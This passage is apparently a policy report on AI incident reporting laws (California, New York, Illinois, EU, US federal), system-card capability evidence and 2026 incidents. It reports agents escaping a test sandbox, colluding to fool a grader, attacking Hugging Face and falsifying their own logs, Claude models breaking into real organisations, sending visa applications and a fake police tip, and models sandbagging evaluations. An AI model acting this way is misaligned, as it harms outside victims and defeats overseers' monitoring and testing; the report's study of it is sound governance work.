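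Investigators can also use other laws. After the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent subpoenas to OpenAI. He sued the company on November 16, 2026, accusing it of violating consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The court has not yet tested this account, but if it is right, even a subpoena may not produce information quickly enough for an early warning.

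### Proposals to strengthen the California law

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 24 that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the attack. The Legislature's session ended a week later. In September Governor Newsom signed bills to certify independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety, and to regulate AI auditors. Then, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited both attempts to make bioweapons with AI and AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. He also convened four experts to recommend changes to the law.

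Newsom's office announced the experts' recommendations on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum safety standards, instead of leaving them to each company, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the experts also wanted wider incident reporting, with a 48-hour deadline, and disclosure of how much computing power companies use to automate AI development.

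The proposed independent testing could matter more for early warning than the shorter deadline. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organisations would give state regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could then learn about a capability during training from someone other than the developer. The plan would also let the state order a model's immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, subject to later court review. Such an order would not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

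These were recommendations, and in mid-November the 15-day deadline and original definitions were still law. Legislators could introduce new bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Senator Josh Becker announced another bill that would make major developers devote a fixed share of their research to safety and publish the amount (KALW, *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, 2026).

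### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among American states that developers should publish safety frameworks. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered their own bills. The New York and Illinois laws each add to California's design.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's law and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. Illinois adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other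 American jurisdiction requires this. An audit addresses a weakness in California's law, under which companies write their own safety rules and report on their own compliance.

The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator far more power. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold and low enough to have covered GPT-4. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model meets the threshold or when they know it will, so the Commission can learn of a model before training ends. The Commission learns the model's scale from the notice, but little about what the model can do.

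The Act requires these developers to test their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds details. Its Safety and Security chapter asks signatories for a safety framework and a model report for each covered model. Signatories send both to the AI Office and publish summaries where needed to manage the risks. In California, by contrast, officials can read only the public version of the model report, with the same redactions.

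The European definition of a serious incident is also broader. It includes serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, test models, and require developers to restrict them or withdraw them from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

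| Law | Who reports | What they disclose | Who receives it | Power to investigate or order changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Framework, model report, internal-use summaries, critical safety incidents | The public gets the first two, Cal OES the others | None for Cal OES; the attorney general can sue |
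| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Framework, model report, safety incidents | The public; the state, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Oversight by the new office; the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Framework; safety practices, for audit | The public; an independent auditor | Compulsory independent audit |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Framework, model report, serious incidents, notice of models meeting the threshold | The AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed | The Commission can demand documents, test models, and require restriction or withdrawal |

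### The federal demand of October 2026

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which threatens to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. Dunne, in an essay published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, credits the order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but not in California, New York or Illinois. In June 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House published a draft Great American AI Act that would apply the approach of California, New York and Illinois at the federal level. An AI Incident Reporting Act followed the same month.

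On October 4, 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It would review how the government receives reports of AI incidents and recommend improvements under existing authorities, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). It had 120 days, until early February 2027, to report.

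Within weeks, the task force made its own demand. After Anthropic told the authorities that its agents had submitted incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during testing, the task force said every AI company must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, quotes the task force as saying that notification "is not optional". The task force also called the duty critical to national security, demanded full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, and warned that the administration would not tolerate late reports.

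The demand lacks the usual parts of a legal duty. The coverage of it cites no statute, and according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the administration didn't say how it would monitor compliance or punish a company that stayed silent. The demand also defines an incident less precisely than California's SB 53 does, though it covers damage too small for that law's definition. Clayton said in an October 17 interview that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A company that concealed an incident would not clearly have broken any rule, but companies that want good relations with the government have reason to comply anyway.

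A federal reporting duty could also mean that California receives fewer reports. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if the reports never go to the state. California might then depend on federal officials to pass warnings on.

### Which duties reach open-weight developers

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for "use, modification, copying", so publishing the weights counts. A developer that trains an open-weight model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must therefore publish a model report, and one with enough revenue must do everything that a large closed developer does. The EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. It also applies to foreign companies that offer models in the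 EU, and those with systemic-risk models must appoint a representative there.

Publishing weights makes some of these duties less useful. If the model report appears on the same day as the weights, governments have no time to prepare, so the internal-use summary is their main source of advance notice. Incident reporting is also less useful, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that can't see how people use its model will discover few.

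California's thresholds miss many of the models that will catch up. As training becomes more efficient, a later developer can match a frontier model with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards isn't a frontier developer unless they also use an enormous amount of computing power. The law covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes specialised biological tools. The text doesn't limit the law to American companies, but a civil penalty means little to a developer with no business or assets in the United States. The EU's lower threshold covers more of the models that catch up, and the EU's power to restrict sales matters to any company that wants European customers.

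California's legislators chose this scope to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also wrote into the law that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation. Starting no later than January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the definitions still fit models at the frontier. If the threshold rises with the frontier, the law will keep covering the companies likely to meet new hazards first, and open-weight developers a few months behind them will have even fewer duties.

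## What model reports have revealed about capabilities

Model reports, or system cards, are the best public evidence on whether closed frontier developers encounter new hazards first and disclose them. Up to late 2026, the main warnings concerned cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that does AI research. The companies use similar language for dangers they have observed and dangers they can't rule out, so readers first need to work out which of the two a warning describes.

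### Measurements, precautions and forecasts

A measured capability is something a model did under known conditions. In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network, and the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts.

OpenAI ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, and on February 5, 2026 it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that this programming model met the threshold, but couldn't rule it out. This is a precautionary classification, a decision to treat a model as dangerous when the evidence is incomplete.

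Model reports can forecast the capabilities of models that nobody has tested yet. In its November 2025 *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, OpenAI judged an earlier model to be below the High threshold and predicted that models would cross it "in the near future".

Public statements can make a precautionary rating look like a measured capability. Fortune (2026) reported a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's "first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. It also reported OpenAI's admission that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. OpenAI had applied the rating as a precaution, but people who read only Altman's post could have taken it for a test result.

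OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model labeled High, and while it is still developing a model labeled Critical. Outsiders therefore learn from a precautionary label mainly which safeguards the company has switched on. The label is still useful as a warning because the company can apply it before the capability is proven, but defenders need measurements to work out which of their systems are exposed.

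### Cyberattacks: OpenAI's first "High" model

OpenAI's forecast came true within three months, if a precautionary High classification counts. The company defines a High model as one that removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting the software flaws that matter to attackers automatically.

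OpenAI based the classification on three tests. The first used professional "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string of text. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on these than GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, a public test of known flaws in web applications, it scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. The difference was much larger on the third test, a private set of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 53%. A scenario counted as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, so these percentages don't measure how reliably a model solves the scenarios.

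OpenAI acknowledged that the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target, and that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for High. It also described behaviour that a benchmark score would not show. In one scenario, the model set off too many security alerts to finish the task, then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and took the flag. The test's designers had left the key there by mistake, but real networks contain such mistakes too, and a company's security staff could learn from the example.

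The outside evidence was weaker. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of its network attack challenges. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 68%, but another older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, solved all of them. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than both older models at finding and exploiting flaws, and it solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks with many stages. Irregular's tests therefore did not confirm a general leap. The February classification looks somewhat premature for that model, but it was a sound warning about the models that would follow within months. OpenAI wrote that it expected such capabilities to spread rapidly.

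### Cyberattacks: Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and claimed a leap in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software first. The model scored near the maximum on two public benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, so they showed little of the advance. Harder benchmarks released later, such as ExploitBench, showed it clearly. Until then, the more informative evidence was that the model had found subtle bugs that had gone unnoticed for years in heavily tested software.

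AISI then ran its own tests and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could solve any tasks at that level before April 2025. A harder test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and completed an average of 22 steps across ten attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

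The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It advised organisations to install security updates and keep thorough logs. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represented an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

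AISI's test results go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in AISI's May follow-up, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten, so a second developer of closed models had matched Anthropic's April result by May.

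Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. In June, Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index that mostly measures skill at exploiting known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people saw no difference between the two models because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview or at benchmarks with no room left for improvement.

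The other half of Anthropic's claim, about finding flaws, is harder to confirm. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which had already been heavily audited and scanned by other AI tools. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

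AISLE's claim suggests that open models already posed part of the hazard when Anthropic raised the alarm, which bears on the premise that closed developers see hazards first. It doesn't show that open models could have done Anthropic's work, because recognising a flaw that someone else has located is easier than searching a whole codebase for one. Anthropic's warning was right about exploiting flaws, but its claim about finding them remains unsettled.

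### Cyberattacks: GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's handling of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is the clearest case so far of a developer publishing a warning almost as soon as it had one. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, stated that the model met the threshold, and OpenAI released the model two days later. The first warning came 27 days before release, although the model report that California requires was not due until release day.

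A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this score was probably inflated. On one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different, publicly known flaw and used that. OpenAI then built a private version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this version, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

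Longer trials provided the decisive evidence. OpenAI's experts, who were not allowed to give Astra ideas, had it attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. After 29 hours, it could run its own code through the browser, outside the protective sandbox, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

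OpenAI's evidence fits its definition of Critical, but the classification still lacks independent confirmation. Irregular confirmed only the improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 tasks on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found a flaw that let a stranger read and change data in a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The claim that Astra can defeat hardened systems therefore depends on work by OpenAI's own staff. Outsiders can't repeat that work because OpenAI withheld the product names to protect systems that may still lack a fix. The software's makers received the details privately, so the most useful part of the warning reached people who could act on it.

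### Biological and chemical weapons

Warnings about chemical and biological weapons are harder to check than warnings about software because nobody can safely test whether a model's help would produce a working weapon. OpenAI's High level means meaningful help for novices in making known severe threats, and its Critical level includes helping experts develop new ones. Anthropic similarly separates known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2), and its system card for Mythos Preview has separate evaluations for each. In the June 2026 system card for the next model, Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. An official who checked only whether the model had crossed that threshold would have missed a serious warning.

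OpenAI treats its recent models as High in biology as a precaution. Four tests inform the decision, all about the practical knowledge that a beginner in a laboratory lacks. Astra passed the thresholds on three:

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Unpublished lab procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
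| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 63.3% | 90% | 80% |
| Published lab procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't lead it to underestimate a model's capabilities. The result in the third row depends on that choice. Astra refused more often than earlier models did, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training, not to greater ability. Astra did not exceed the threshold on any test for the Critical level, though OpenAI set those thresholds provisionally, using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

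SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before release and recorded its highest score yet on virology troubleshooting. On two other tests Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But when rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That version also produced the first answer to get full marks on SecureBio's screening evasion test, which appears to concern the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio's experts doubted the method would be efficient and reliable in practice. This finding is more useful than a High label to companies that screen orders, because it identifies a protection that may need strengthening.

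These scores do not measure whether novices could do harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. AISI checked a selection of the AI-written plans in a laboratory and confirmed that they were feasible.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested 153 novices on carrying out laboratory tasks, which is much harder than planning them. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they don't support the idea that the models turned beginners into competent virologists.

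The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The warning about novices therefore looks premature for the older models and is still untested for the newer ones. Trials with human participants take longer than the time between model releases, so their results will usually arrive too late to check a new model's report.

### AI that does AI research

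Developers also track how much of their own researchers' work their models can do. A model that speeds up AI research could shorten the time between one hazard and the next, leaving governments less time to respond to each. OpenAI rates a model High in this category if it matches a capable mid-career research engineer. It ruled out that level for GPT-5.3-Codex in February and placed Astra below it in September.

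Outsiders could not have produced some of the results behind those decisions. One test uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's experiments that each took its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, more than GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's threshold. Another test requires the model to write efficient code for OpenAI's own hardware.

The Mythos Preview system card includes a survey of Anthropic employees and examples of how the model fell short of the company's researchers and engineers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate.

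The closest independent evidence comes from AISI's tests, in which models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time by mid-2025, up from under 5% in late 2023. These results support the trend in the companies' own measures, but software tasks are only part of research. Outsiders can't currently test this warning because they can't check what share of a company's work its models lead. A government with access to the companies' internal records could test it.

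### How far the reports show a trajectory

A government that wants to predict when the next hazard will arrive needs measurements it can compare over time, and system cards are poor at providing them. By the time OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it had retired two of the three tests behind its first High classification because models were scoring close to the maximum. It had also changed how it scored ExploitBench, which slightly raised the results. On the test of published laboratory procedures, it described 54% as the experts' "consensus" score in February and as their 80th-percentile score in September. These may all be reasonable improvements, but a reader comparing the cards can't tell how much of a change comes from the model and how much from the test.

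Outside testers who give the same test to models from several companies do better. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that results from CyScenarioBench were comparable between developers. Adding the later result for Astra gives a rough trajectory:

| Model | Announced | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 29.2% |
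| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59% |

These numbers support the companies' claim that cyber capabilities rose steeply in 2026, but they can't be used to predict when the next jump will come. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute cut this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether this was the start of a faster trend. A government that had planned around the eight-month figure would have prepared too late, particularly since AISI puts open-weight models only four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber.

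Models can also distort their own test results. OpenAI reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology without being told to. In some cases it reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. Astra could underperform without detection when OpenAI instructed it to. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than high scores are that it is dangerous.

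Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) recommends that developers report the smaller skills that a dangerous capability depends on, as soon as they find them and before they deploy the model. National AI safety institutes would receive the reports and alert one another. Governments would then see the trajectory more clearly, because they could watch several of these skills appear one after another without waiting for a company to decide that its model had crossed a threshold. Every developer would have to use the same list of skills. The paper suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI companies, lead the effort to agree on that list, which would give the companies a large say in what they had to report.

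## What incident reports have revealed, and how incidents came to light

Incident reports can reveal behaviour that developers didn't think to test for. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises that Anthropic had meant to be simulations. In a September follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious. Its system cards had described milder forms of the same tendencies, but they would have given an official little reason to expect attacks on real companies.

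Governments can learn from AI incidents only if someone notices them and passes the information on. Where a law requires companies to report incidents, its definition of an incident determines whether a company must report a particular event.

### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes events that nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, which many governments use as a reference, covers only events that led to harm, as does the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident".

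On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary guidance that includes a definition written for AI agents. The guidance is meant for companies that train or test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

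A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set, according to National Law Review. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that the definition applies even if the actions affect nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

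Suppose a company asks an agent to check its invoices. If the agent pays one without permission, that could be a control incident. If it tries to pay but a spending limit stops it, that is a near miss. If a criminal hides a command in an invoice and the agent obeys, the payment is not a control incident, because a control incident must be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. It may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem.

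California's "critical safety incident" is far narrower in most respects. Apart from some cases of deception by a model, it requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so none of the invoice examples would qualify. But it also covers some events that are not control incidents, such as when human hackers steal model weights and someone dies as a result. New York's RAISE Act adopts the California definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so it will have the same gaps.

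### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on July 16. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions.

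OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21.

OpenAI then invited outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public account of the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked within dates OpenAI had set. They had access to over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

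They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had been communicating. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without completing the tasks, but their reasoning showed that they expected the automatic grader to check how they got them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the grader, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to evade.

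This changed the explanation of the attack. According to KQED, OpenAI first said the agents thought Hugging Face might hold the test answers. That account was right about what had happened and who was responsible, which was enough to alert other companies. An agency that wanted to prevent a similar attack would have needed the later explanation.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained successful falsifications, all of them small. This appears to be new. By June, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and in none of them did an agent take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence.

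The finding shows that an AI agent's own record may not be reliable evidence of what it did. The October federal guidance advises operators to keep logs where agents can't interfere with them. That advice is as relevant to a hospital running an open-weight agent as it is to OpenAI.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

On August 10, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told the committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A Cal OES spokesperson later said the law was not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. According to KQED, the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

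Snow's conclusion is easy to defend under three of the law's four definitions, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the catastrophic scale. It is harder to defend under the deception clause, which exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, so the exemption doesn't obviously apply to agents that falsified their own records. METR published its finding about the falsified records 16 days after Snow spoke.

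The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably argue that agents trying to fool a test grader don't meet that standard. Developers make the first judgment, so Cal OES may never see a borderline case if they decide it falls outside the law.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. An OpenAI spokesperson also said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. A legal duty to report is more plausible in Europe, because the Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt.

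### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines connected.

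The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even though it identified the target as a real company in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and then used what it obtained to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents itself, but these organisations might never have learned of the intrusions without Anthropic's search. A reporting duty on the developer is most useful in cases like these, provided the developer searches for intrusions.

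In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those more closely and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had relied on the models' statements that they were in a simulation, and called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. For the September report, it replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the environment was real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued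 their tasks recklessly.

Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated exercise based on the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautioned that the results may not carry over to real systems. Still, other developers and government testers could try to repeat the measurement, which they can't do with a description of a single incident.

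### Visa applications and a false tip to the police

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed less serious events that it had found by extending its search to other kinds of test. In one, a model that couldn't open a practice copy of a government form found the real form online and submitted it. The State Department said Claude had sent it 20 incomplete visa applications and that it had processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. A department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026).

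In another case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 found a police website asking for information about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip. A spam filter caught it before detectives in Philadelphia saw it. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone.

Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident under the federal definition. The false tip also seems to fit, because the agencies list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example. The agent had already gone beyond its task when the spam filter caught the message, so the tip was not a near miss. It is doubtful whether either event was "significant", since neither did much damage.

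The break-ins raise a different doubt about the definition. A company might call the attacks instructed, because Anthropic had told its models to hack and had not said which systems they could attack. But the definition includes implicit limits, which suggests otherwise, since an operator who sets up a sealed exercise plainly doesn't want attacks on outsiders. California's definition covers none of these events.

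The visa applications matter more as a warning than for the harm they caused. In the applications and in some of the later break-ins, the practice target was unavailable and the model turned to a real one. Most of the applications came about five months before the earliest break-in that Anthropic has found. If Anthropic had noticed them at the time, it might have checked whether its hacking tests were sealed off from real systems. The applications are the best argument in the 2026 record for reporting minor incidents and near misses.

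### How the cases came to light

In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence didn't mean they had none. By October, Meta and Google had disclosed cases too. Meta's systems had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of outside organisations, according to Mission Local. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar commentary by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says Google was slow to confirm a May breach involving its Gemini model. It also names Services Australia's Medicare portal among the victims and says OpenAI notified Australia of a breach.

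OpenAI has also reported that its agents interacted in unintended ways with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the research lab Transluce separately recorded agents that probably belonged to OpenAI trying and failing to attack the Education Department's website.

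| Case | What happened | Who discovered it | Who told a government | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI agents left a test and broke into the company's systems | Hugging Face; OpenAI later identified its own agents | OpenAI | Not in California, according to Cal OES; possibly in the EU |
| Anthropic's test break-ins, from January 2026 | Claude models attacked four real targets | Anthropic, in old transcripts | Unclear; Anthropic told the victims and the public | Not in California; possibly in the EU |
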